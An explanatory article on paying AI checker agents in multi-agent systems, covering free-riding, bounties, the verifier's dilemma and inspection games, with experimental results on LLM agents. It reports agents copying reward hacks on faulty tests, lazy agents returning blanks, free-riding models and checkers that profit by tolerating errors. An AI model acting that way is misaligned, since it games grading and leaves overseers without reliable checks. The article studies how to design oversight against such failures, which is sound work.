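# Paying for Oversight: Incentives for Checking Work in Multi-Agent AI Systems

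## Why checking goes unpaid

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on one task. Each agent is usually a language model with its own instructions, some tools (such as a search engine or a code editor) and its own part of the task. One agent may plan, several may write code or look things up, and another may combine the results. Many of these systems also include a checker, an agent that reviews, monitors or verifies the work of another agent, called the author agent.

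*Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training groups of AI agents by reinforcement learning (adjusting a model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely), gives its "Verifier Agent" short instructions. The agent must examine each reasoning step, formula and conclusion in the newest solution from a "Solver Agent", then approve or reject it. It could approve the solution without examining any of it, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether the agent did the checking.

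Careless approval is associated with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classifies failures in runs of language-model agents and places 23.5% of them under validating finished work. Incorrect verification, which means approving wrong output, distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other category. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. These are correlations, and a hard task may cause both the error and the failure to notice it. The classification also counts an agent's checks on its own output.

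An agent that checks work well uses more computing time, generates more text, and delivers later. The usual ways of rewarding a group of agents give the checker little or nothing in return.

### Six coding agents

In a hypothetical example, six agents write patches (small changes to a program) for a client and split the earnings equally. Each patch earns 10 dollars, but one in ten is faulty, and each fault that gets through costs the group 60 dollars. Any agent can carefully review another agent's patch. The review costs the reviewer 2 dollars and catches 80% of faults, which the agent that wrote the patch then repairs for free.

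Without a review, a patch is worth 10 − 0.10 × 60 = 4 dollars on average. With a review, only 2% of patches still carry a fault, so the average rises to 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 8.80 dollars. The review adds 4.80 dollars for the group and costs 2. But the reviewer pays the full 2 dollars and receives only a sixth of the gain, or 0.80, so it loses 1.20. Each of the other five gains 0.80 at no cost.

Suppose instead that every agent writes one patch and reviews one. Each takes home $6.80, compared with $4.00 if nobody reviews, so all six prefer that everyone reviews. Yet an agent that skips its review while the other five do theirs takes home $8.00 and leaves the others with $6.00 each. Skipping a review saves an agent $2.00 and loses it $0.80 whatever the others do, so every agent skips its own and each ends up with $4.00. This is free-riding, which means taking a share of a common benefit without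 bearing its cost.

Whether a reviewer gains from checking depends on group size and the fault rate. With two agents, the reviewer's share would be 2.40, enough to make the review worthwhile for it. With three, the share would be 1.60, which is not enough. The group of six gains from reviews once about 4% of patches are faulty, but a reviewer considering only its own share would need a fault rate of 25%. Between those two rates, nobody does the reviews even though the group would benefit from them.

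### Where the reward goes

Checking goes unpaid partly because the agents split the gain equally. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzes the economics of free-riding in groups with a common output. It concludes that free-riding creates a role for an outside principal, whose job is to run incentive schemes whose payments don't have to add up to what the team produced. Giving some agents larger shares is only a partial fix, because a reviewer needs about 42% of the gain before a 2-dollar review pays, and only two of the six agents can hold a share that large at the same time.

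Something similar can happen in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which a planning agent sets the steps and monitors progress while a reasoning agent carries them out. The training method gave one reward for the final answer and credited it equally to every turn by either agent. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied the planning agent, and the score on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Adding an instruction against trivial responses raised the score to 75.6, though the reasoning agent still had less influence on the exchange than before training.

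In that experiment, the lazy agent was the worker, and the monitor did most of the thinking. Zhang and colleagues also trace part of the laziness to the training formula, which divides by the number of turns and so favours shorter exchanges when the final reward is the same. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. The experiment therefore does not show that reward-sharing alone caused the laziness. The formula may discourage checking more than reward-sharing does, because a review adds a turn.

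Apart from the problem of sharing, many designers reward only the finished output. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that developers often give feedback only on the final answer, and that a single score for it doesn't show what the checker did. For example, a sound patch that nobody read, a sound patch that a reviewer read closely, and a faulty patch that was fixed after a reviewer caught the error may be among the six agents' patches that reach the client in working order. All three earn 10 dollars. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, explain that pay can depend only on total output when that is all anyone observes.

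Suppose the agents abolish the common pot and each keeps what its own patches earn, minus what its own faults cost. Every author agent then has a good reason to write carefully, but reviewing other agents' patches becomes less attractive. The whole 4.80-dollar benefit of a review now goes to the author agent, and the reviewer's loss grows from 1.20 to the full 2 dollars. If the client has to absorb the 60-dollar damage instead, the group gets none of the benefit, and even six agents acting as one would have no reason to spend 2 dollars preventing it.

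### Why a designer cannot simply pay for care

The designer (the person, firm or program that sets the payment rules from outside the group) could try to fix this by paying a reviewer 2 dollars for each careful review, but would have to tell a careful review from a token one.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) and cannot see everything the agent knows or does. The position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to systems in which a supervisor agent splits up a job, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines the results. It borrows the standard terms moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is hidden action by an agent once it has the job, such as whether a checker read the patch. Adverse selection is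 hidden information about what the agent is like beforehand, such as whether the checker could spot the fault if it did read the patch. Agency loss is the resulting gap between what the principal wanted and what the system does.

A supervisor can't easily see how a sub-agent did its work. Rauba and colleagues point out that each sub-agent works inside its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and that what it saw there does not automatically reach the supervisor. A model's parameters are hard to interpret even for someone who can read them. Its reasoning may stay hidden, and its later explanation may not match how it reached the verdict. A supervisor that took in everything would also need room for all the sub-agents' material at once, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. For a human supervisor, watching can take longer than doing the task. In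 the running example, rereading the patch to learn whether the reviewer read it costs about another 2 dollars.

The textbook solution to hidden effort is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. The miner finds gold worth either $500 or $2,000, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. Under a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

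Outcomes are much weaker evidence of effort in reviewing than in gold mining. A patch turns out sound 98% of the time after a careful review and 90% of the time without one. Someone who was 50% confident that the reviewer had read the patch would become only 52% confident on learning that it worked. The mine owner, also starting at 50% confidence in hard work, would move to 67% on seeing a large find. A fault that gets through is stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely without a review, but such faults are rare and sometimes occur even after a careful review.

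It is debatable how far the economic analogy holds for language models. Much of the position paper concerns scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals, and a sceptic may doubt that models calculate in the way economic theory assumes. The paper argues that this assumption may fit these agents better than it fits people, because developers explicitly train them to optimise objectives, but it offers no experimental evidence for this. However, agents can neglect unrewarded checking without scheming and with hardly any calculation. It is enough that their behaviour moves towards what earns reward and that checking takes more effort than its reward justifies.

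### What a reward is for an AI agent

A language model does not get tired and has no use for money, so "reward" here means whatever the agent's behaviour responds to. In practice, that can be a training signal, a payoff written into the agent's instructions, or money and resources that go to the agent's owner. Different people control each of these.

The developer who trains the model controls the training signal, a number that determines how training adjusts the model's weights. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" to mean that this signal makes a behaviour more probable, without implying that the model thinks about rewards. Reviewing lowers the agent's reward through a deduction for length or computing time, or by displacing work that would have earned reward. They also distinguish the reward from what the principal values. In their toy example, the principal assigns 1.0 to a correct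 answer that raises no flag and 0.5 to an error that the checker catches, but in their basic model the checker earns its bonus only for the catch. A designer may well have to reward the checker for catching errors, even though it would prefer that there were no errors to catch.

Whoever writes the agent's instructions controls any payoff stated in the prompt, such as "each review costs you 2 points". This may be the engineer who assembled the system or a supervisor agent that writes prompts for other agents. They can change the payoff in seconds without retraining the model, but the change affects its behavior only to the extent that the model acts on the numbers in its prompt.

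Money matters most where the agents belong to different firms. A client or the marketplace operator sets the price, and the payment affects the agent's behaviour through its owner, who can retrain the model, rewrite its prompt, give it more computing time or withdraw it. The three incentives can conflict. For example, a marketplace may promise a fee for each review while the owner, who pays for the computing time, instructs the agent to keep reviews short. A scheme that works on a model in training may have no effect on a model that only reads about the payoff. The dollars in the running example can stand for any of the three incentives.

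### Checking, punishing and the second free ride

Perhaps the agents could police each other and fine any agent that skips a review. This enforcement involves two separate acts, checking and punishing. Checking produces information, such as that a patch has a fault or that an agent never read it. Punishing uses that information to penalize the agent at fault.

Monitoring and punishing take different amounts of resources. *Constraints on cooperation shape hierarchical versus distributed structure in human groups* (Zefferman, 2023) models a monitor that uses resources on every person it watches, whether or not they offend, but draws on its reserve for punishment only when a free-rider turns up. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) separated the two acts further in a laboratory experiment. Participants paid 1 unit to inspect a randomly drawn group member. A cheater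 was then fined automatically, at no cost to anyone else, and the successful monitor collected a bounty. Software can often work the same way, with most of the resources going to finding out which agent skipped its review and almost none to cutting that agent's reward.

When agents must punish at their own expense, they may also be tempted to cooperate but leave the monitoring and sanctioning to others. This is the second-order free-rider problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game with ten agents. Contributing costs an agent 1 and adds 3 to a pot that all participants share equally. A punisher contributes and also pays 0.35 per non-contributor to take 2 from each. If eight agents contribute and two do not, the payoffs are as follows.

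| What the agent does | Nobody punishes | One agent punishes | Three agents punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes, leaves punishing to others | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Contributes and punishes | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Contributes nothing | 2.40 | 0.40 | −3.60 |

A single punisher is enough to make contributing nothing the worst choice instead of the best. But the punisher earns 0.70 less than a contributor who does not punish, and the gap does not shrink when others also punish. Dong and colleagues show that learning agents are pushed away from punishing more strongly as the expected number of non-contributors grows. In their calculations, every starting mix of agents ended without cooperation.

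The gap between punishers and bystanders closes when there is nobody left to punish. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) note in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* that the two groups then become hard to tell apart and do equally well, so the number of punishers can drift down until free-riders return.

When Dong and colleagues also let agents punish the bystanders, with the same penalty and the same loss to the punisher, stable cooperation became possible, although only one of the three simulated runs they plot reached it. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that somebody must then punish those who fail to punish the bystanders, and so on without end, unless the members contribute to a central fund beforehand. Dong and colleagues prefer to push agents that behave alike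 towards punishing alike. This also restored stable cooperation in their calculations, but it works because the designer builds the tendency into the agents.

If one of the six coding agents wants to fine a colleague for skipping a review, it must first establish that the colleague skipped it. The surest way is to read the patch, which costs the agent 2 dollars and returns to it a sixth of any benefit.

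## What AI agents do when checking and enforcement are unpaid

In the example of the six coding agents, the payoffs imply that no agent should ever review a patch. In experiments, some language models follow this kind of reasoning and others do not. The experiments below measure related behaviour, such as giving to a common pot, punishing, warning teammates, and working harder for a promised bonus. None directly measures how often an agent carefully reviews another agent's work when the review earns it nothing.

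### Giving, rewarding and punishing

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents, all running the same model, play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. With all seven agents in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it put in. A reviewer in the running example gets back more, 0.80 dollars for every 2 dollars spent on a review, or 0.40 per dollar.

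Before contributing, each agent also chooses between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the sanctioning group see what the others contributed and can then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing them. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes away 3. Agents get new identifiers every round and cannot send messages, so they can't build a reputation or return a favour to a particular agent.

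Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared conventional models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
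| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The table's top four models, all conventional, never free-rode, and Llama-3.3-70B gave slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the original human experiment. At the bottom of the table, o1-mini justified one of its choices by writing that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The paper concludes that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but not all of them behaved like o1-mini. At medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, though it gave only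 about half its tokens. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, and every model in the table dates from early 2025 or before.

People in the human experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. These ratios don't show how much the agents spent on punishment, but their earnings allow a rough estimate. A punishment destroys four tokens, while a reward only moves one from one agent to another, so punishments can be estimated by comparing what the agents earned with what their contributions alone would have produced. This gives about one punishment per agent per round for Llama-3.3-70B, almost none for GPT-4o, between two and three for o3-mini at high reasoning, and nearly one for o1-mini. This suggests that the models that contributed least to the pot were not the least willing to punish.

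Combined with the ratio in the table, the estimate implies that each Llama agent gave away well over half of its 20 extra tokens in rewards. The average agent lost nothing by this, because it received as many rewards as it gave. The payoffs still created a second-order free-rider problem, because an agent that stopped giving rewards would have kept receiving them, but the Llama agents mostly kept giving.

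Paying for sanctions does not guarantee cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a four-player public goods game on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, the same as the reviewer's return in the running example. One version adds a punishment stage, in which players can again pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

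In earlier experiments with people, the punishment stage raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among Teo's agents, it lowered contributions at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. One reason is that at three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, but contributions still fell by 0.51 tokens. Replacing the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points" made no consistent difference.

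Three problems weaken the comparison with people. Without punishment, the agents' final contributions were already between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens, so some of them had no room for a 12-token rise (although that can't explain a fall). Teo's software counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, which understates how much the agents punished. A more basic problem is that the contribution prompts Teo reproduces do not mention the punishment stage, so the agents may not have known, when they chose how much to give, that giving little could get them punished. If so, the result is better evidence of how badly the agents aimed their punishments than of whether a known threat would deter them.

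### Warnings and rejections among coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies a task closer to the work of the six coding agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent in the study received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned whatever wrong answer would pass the faulty test.

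In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, nearly all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. In some networks the honest agents stayed silent, and in others they posted warnings that the test was faulty. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating in the silent networks and 12% in the networks with warnings.

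Vaid planted the agents that gave those unpaid warnings, and they made up a quarter of each network. They didn't have to do the work of finding the faulty test themselves. The experiment therefore measures how much the warnings help, but not how many agents would look for problems to report. A study by Paglieri and colleagues, which Vaid cites, offers some evidence that agents speak up unprompted. Its agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group, though they had no means of stopping it.

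In smaller experiments in the same study, a warning's effect depended heavily on when and where it appeared. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no verdict, but 82% copied it if the team's shared record already listed it as accepted. A note in the record itself had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note and 81 of 84 cheated without it.

Vaid also tested separate networks of four positions in which a reviewer agent running gpt-5.6-luna read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A worker agent then saw each cheat in the record with the reviewer's verdict attached, and 59 of the 172 workers (34%) still cheated. By comparison, 94% of workers cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in an earlier experiment, and 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Cheating therefore spread even though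 the reviewer caught almost every case. One plausible reason is that the rejected code stayed in the record, where it showed the next agent a method that would pass the test.

The reviewer and the workers all ran on gpt-5.6-luna. The model often copied the cheat when it was a worker, but it recognised the same cheat nearly every time when it was assigned to review, and Vaid describes no bonus for doing so. This suggests that assigning the task matters a good deal, at least when the fault is visible in the code. However, an answer tailored to a test is fairly easy to spot, and a subtle bug in a patch would take more work to find.

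### Promising a bonus

There is only poor evidence that writing a payoff into an agent's prompt will get it to check work it won't check unpaid, though this is the easiest remedy to try.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave AI agents 60 office-type tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars or answering questions from a set of documents. A program could check every answer. Su ran each task under four conditions, for 240 runs. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half added a message about competition that tied the agent's bonus and "continued employment" to demonstrating success, though no money was paid.

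In this test, promising agents a bonus made little difference to their work or to what they reported about it. With the same small model and computing budget, agents succeeded on 90.0% of tasks under the neutral prompt and 86.7% with the promised bonus, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.62). They claimed success on 90.0% and 88.3% of tasks, respectively.

Su's other comparison changed the agents' resources. A program sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger thinking budget, checked all answers and allowed one retry after a failure. Success rose to 100% and costs rose 4.8 times. All of the improvement came from the calendar tasks, where the small model had managed 60% under the neutral prompt. The designer's program gave the agents more resources; they did not decide to try harder. Because the program changed the model, the budget and the retries together,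 it is unclear which of them helped. For the six coding agents, the equivalent would be to spend money on a stronger model and more computing time for the review step, instead of telling the reviewer that reviews earn points.

The finding on promised bonuses rests on only 15 calendar tasks, because agents already succeeded on every task of the other three types and had no room to improve. Two other studies have broadly similar results. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares incentives across six tasks and finds that restating a goal the agent already has, for example by naming its performance metric, hardly affects behaviour. This conclusion covers only verbal incentives, not those built into the task's payoffs, such as an expected penalty in a bargaining game. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offering money to Mistral 7B, a small model, raised its average self-reported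 motivation before the task from 81 to 85, but its performance and answer length both fell slightly.

### From these experiments to unpaid reviews

It is unclear how much of this evidence, starting with the games, applies to checking. Players in a token game learn for free what everyone else did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list each member's contribution in the prompt, and *Outraged AI* (2025), which lets an unaffected observer pay to punish an unfair split, also provides the details of the split. In the running example, the 2 dollars pay for finding out what was done. A model that readily punishes a free-rider named in its prompt might never open the patch to find out who the free-rider is.

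Contributing to the pot is a better stand-in for reviewing than punishing is, because contributors and reviewers both give up something of their own for a shared benefit. On that reading, the conventional models' results are encouraging. But the contributor's sacrifice exists only in the rules of the game, since an agent needs no more computing time to write "20" than to write "0". A careful review does take more computing time, and an agent whose training favoured short answers may skip it even if it contributes generously in a token game.

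A payoff stated in a prompt also differs from a reward in training. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the reasoning agent became lazy under a reward shared across all turns, without being told that laziness was advantageous. Su's result therefore gives little reason to expect that rewarding reviews in training would fail. Similarly, Llama was generous under stated costs, but it might not stay generous after training that rewarded each agent for its own earnings.

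Much of the unpaid cooperation that does appear probably comes from training. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's payoffs in single runs and found that Llama-3.3-70B gave between 18.5 and 18.8 tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5 and whether punishing cost 1 token or 3. An agent weighing costs against benefits should have responded to at least some of these changes. Teo found that Qwen models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, opened with higher contributions than the untuned versions. Instruction tuning affected opening contributions more than any other setting Teo varied, although the untuned models also needed a different style of prompt.

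The clearest case is in Vaid's study, where agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while most gpt-5.6-luna agents copied the cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the gap. Claude was following instructions to report a fault in its own task, so the result is evidence of honesty under pressure more than of willingness to inspect other agents' work. The result also may not extend to other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

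A designer could reasonably use a model that checks without pay. This would save the cost of a payment scheme, and these experiments don't rule it out. But the designer would be relying on the behaviour of one version of one model, and should measure that behaviour on real reviews, with the effort they require, and again whenever the model or its training changes. Vaid's results also favour assigning the review to a specific agent and issuing its warning before the system accepts the work.

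Later training or replacement can also eliminate willing reviewers. Suppose three of the six coding agents review one patch each, out of habit, and the other three review nothing. The group earns 38.40 dollars, or 6.40 per agent, but each reviewer has spent 2 dollars and keeps only 4.40. If the designer then trains the agents on their individual earnings, the training will push the reviewers to stop reviewing, and if the designer replaces the lowest earners, the reviewers will be removed.

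## Rewards for errors found, and planted errors

A bounty is a reward that a checker receives only when it finds a real error. Bounties avoid part of the difficulty of paying for careful review. The designer cannot see whether a reviewer read a patch, but a reviewer that finds a fault can point to the line and show the patch failing. The designer then has to confirm only the reported faults, which is much less work than repeating every review.

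In the running example, where one patch in ten is faulty, a reviewer loses 1.20 dollars on each unpaid review and finds a fault in 8% of patches. A bounty of 15 dollars per fault found would offset that loss on average, so any larger bounty makes the review worth doing.

Suppose the author agents improve until only one patch in a hundred is faulty. The reviewer then finds a fault in 0.8% of patches, its share of the group's gain falls from $0.80 to $0.08, and the bounty has to exceed $240.

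Both figures assume the designer pays the bounty with outside money. If the bounty came out of the six agents' shared earnings, the reviewer would pay a sixth of its own bounty, and the thresholds would rise to 18 and 288 dollars.

### Why no fixed bounty is enough

Write p for the fault rate, d for the share of faults that a review catches, c for the cost of a review, L for the damage from a fault that gets through, n for the number of agents and B for the bounty. A review pays for the reviewer when

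d × p × (B + L/n) > c, which means B > c/(d × p) − L/n.

With the numbers of the running example, the bounty must exceed 2.5/p − 10 dollars.

| Fault rate | Bounty needed | Reviews per bounty earned | Average payout per review | Value of a review to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15 | 12.5 | $1.20 | $4.80 |
| 2% | $115 | 62.5 | $1.84 | $0.96 |
| 1% | $240 | 125 | $1.92 | $0.48 |
| 0.1% | $2,490 | 1,250 | $1.99 | $0.05 |

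No fixed bounty works at every fault rate. A reviewer cannot find faults more often than they occur, so its average income from a review is at most p × (B + L/n). This falls below the cost of the review once faults are rare enough. With a 1,000-dollar bounty, that happens when fewer than about one patch in 400 is faulty.

Checking can make faults rare, because author agents may take more care when reviewers catch their faults. Reviewers who are paid for finding faults then lose their income, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

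The term comes from cryptocurrencies, where it first described a slightly different problem. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) explains it for Ethereum, a network whose members run programs and keep a shared ledger, and credits the idea to an earlier paper by Luu and co-authors. Members called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner earns a reward and adds the next entries to the ledger. Every miner is also required to check the others' entries, but no one is paid for this, and a long check puts a miner behind in the race. A miner that skips the check risks building on an entry that the rest of the network rejects. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) gives an example of the dilemma from July 2015, when Bitcoin's ledger split and the network was temporarily derailed.

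Teutsch and Reitwießner also explain why the obvious payments don't solve the problem. A fee for checking, however large, doesn't ensure that the checker looked at anything. A bounty encourages a proper check only if the checker has some reason to believe there is an error to find.

So whether a bounty motivates checking depends on the fault rate the checker expects. If 5% of patches are faulty but the reviewer thinks 1% are, a $100 bounty will not get it to check, though $40 would be enough if it knew the true rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the similar problem of how human workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability affect the effort they put in when working with it.

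At a 1% fault rate, the group may not want every patch reviewed anyway, because a review costs 2 dollars and prevents an average of 0.48 dollars of damage. Reviewing every patch would be worthwhile only if a fault that got through cost more than 250 dollars, rather than the 60 dollars assumed here.

Checking a sample may still be right, because the checks may keep the fault rate low. Suppose the author agents write carefully as long as someone reviews one patch in ten, but return to a 10% fault rate once the reviews stop. The sample then costs 0.20 dollars per patch and prevents 5.40 dollars of damage. It also lets the designer notice if the fault rate changes. The designer pays for a tenth as many reviews, but the reviewer of a sampled patch still needs a bounty of 240 dollars for each fault found.

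### Paying for correct results

The designer could instead pay a reviewer whenever a patch it reviewed turns out to be sound. The designer then doesn't have to know whether the patch was faulty before the review, but this scheme is far more expensive.

At a 1% fault rate, a review raises the chance that a patch is sound from 99% to 99.8%. The fee has to be 240 dollars, the same as the bounty, for that improvement to earn the reviewer 1.92 dollars. But the reviewer collects the fee on almost every patch, including the ones it never opened, so the designer pays about 239.50 dollars per review, compared with 1.92 dollars for the bounty. At a 10% fault rate, the fee costs the designer about 14.70 dollars per review and the bounty 1.20 dollars.

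Researchers have mostly studied this problem with human overseers. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call it the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their finding that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. An organisation may then reasonably put off adopting a better system, drop the oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. This fits the running example, where a patch with a 5% chance of a fault is worth reviewing even when the average chance is 1%.

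Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a person receives an AI system's answer, decides how much effort to spend checking it, and submits a final answer. The employer cannot see the effort and pays according to which submitted answers are correct. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complex pay rules can require less, but for a person indifferent to risk the payment still grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the first bound rises tenfold and the second doubles. The result also applies when the employer checks only a random subset of answers or pays workers for agreeing with each other.

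The theorem does not apply to a bounty, because a bounty depends on whether the AI's original answer was wrong as well as on the final answer. The theorem also rests on two assumptions that a designer of AI systems can sometimes avoid. One is that payments cannot be negative, which Yin and colleagues require but a training signal does not. A developer could subtract 239 from every reward, which would remove the expense, but the learning agent would still have to detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points in how often it is rewarded.

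The proof also requires a single payment rule that sustains effort at every error rate. A designer that knows the fault rate can instead pay by the batch. Suppose the reviewer earns a prize only if all 100 patches in a batch are sound. At a 1% fault rate, this happens 37% of the time without reviews and 82% of the time with them. A prize of about 425 dollars then makes all 100 reviews worthwhile for the reviewer, at an average cost of 3.50 dollars per review. But batches must be longer when faults are rarer, and the reviewer must not learn partway through that a fault has got past it, or it will stop reviewing.

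### When author agents respond to the checks

The calculations so far take the fault rate as given. Agarwal and colleagues model an author agent and a checker that respond to each other. The author agent gains Ω by cutting corners, for example because its training has rewarded answers that only look right. It receives r_A if its work passes an audit or is not audited, and a lower reward r_M if an audit finds the work wrong. The checker receives r_catch for exposing wrong work. It loses r_audit for every audit and a further r_fp if the audited work is correct, which counts as a false alarm in the model.

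If r_catch = 10, r_fp = 2, r_audit = 1, Ω = 2 and the gap between r_A and r_M is 8, the author agent gains 2 by cutting corners but then loses 8 if the checker audits. Cutting corners is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of an audit is below 25%.

The checker makes a similar calculation. An audit earns it 10 − 1 = 9 if the work is wrong and loses it 2 + 1 = 3 if the work is correct. The expected gain and loss balance when 75% of the work is correct, so the checker does better by auditing more below that level and less above it.

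Neither agent can settle on a fixed choice. If the checker always audits, the author agent always works correctly, and auditing then only loses money. If the checker stops auditing, the author agent cuts corners, and auditing becomes profitable again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each agent varies its choice at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from changing:

- chance of correct work = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)
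- chance of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Under these formulas, the author agent's rewards affect only the rate of audits, and the checker's rewards affect only the rate of correct work. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, calls this the strategic incentive effect. Oddly, it means that a designer can't make correct work more common by changing the author agent's rewards.

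| Rewards | Correct work | Audited work | Wrong work that escapes an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 75% | 25% | 18.8% |
| Gap between r_A and r_M doubled to 16 | 75% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| r_catch raised from 10 to 22 | 87.5% | 25% | 9.4% |

Doubling the author agent's penalty halves the auditing and leaves the quality of the work unchanged. At first, the heavier penalty makes the author agent more careful. The checker then finds fewer errors and audits less, until cutting corners is as tempting as before. With less auditing, slightly more wrong work gets through. Raising the checker's bounty does improve the work, but with diminishing returns. Getting to 99% correct would take a bounty (r_catch) of 298, because a checker has little reason to audit when errors are rare, which is the verifier's dilemma.

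Real agents may never settle at these figures. Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training because, as they point out, learning agents generally do not move towards the equilibrium. If the author agent happens to be correct 90% of the time, the checker loses 1.80 per audit on average, so training pushes it to audit less, and the author agent's work later gets worse. A designer who measured the system just after raising the penalty would see an improvement that might not last.

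An outcome in which all work is correct and the checker audits all of it is possible only if r_audit + r_fp is zero or less, which means the designer would have to fully compensate the checker for audits that find nothing. The designer would then face the earlier problem of telling a careful audit from a token one.

### When the effects reverse

The result for penalties depends on keeping the two agents' rewards separate. If the checker's bounty comes out of the author agent's penalty, doubling the penalty also doubles the bounty. r_catch then rises to 20, and correct work rises from 75% to about 86%. The heavier penalty improves the work in this case because it also gives the checker more reason to look.

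The result for bounties can reverse if the checker chooses its audit rate first and the author agent responds to that rate. With the starting values, auditing slightly more than 25% of the work deters all corner-cutting, so the checker finds nothing and loses about 0.75 per piece of work. If it audits slightly less than 25%, the author agent cuts corners every time and the checker earns about 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 per piece. A checker whose only income is bounties therefore earns more by letting the errors continue.

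If the checker also earns, say, 4 for each piece of work that is correct when submitted, deterring errors earns it 4 − 0.75 = 3.25. That is more than the 2.25 it would earn by tolerating them, so it audits enough to deter them. But if the designer raises the bounty from 10 to 22, tolerating errors earns the checker 0.25 × 21 = 5.25. It then lowers its audit rate, and the author agent goes from always working correctly to never doing so.

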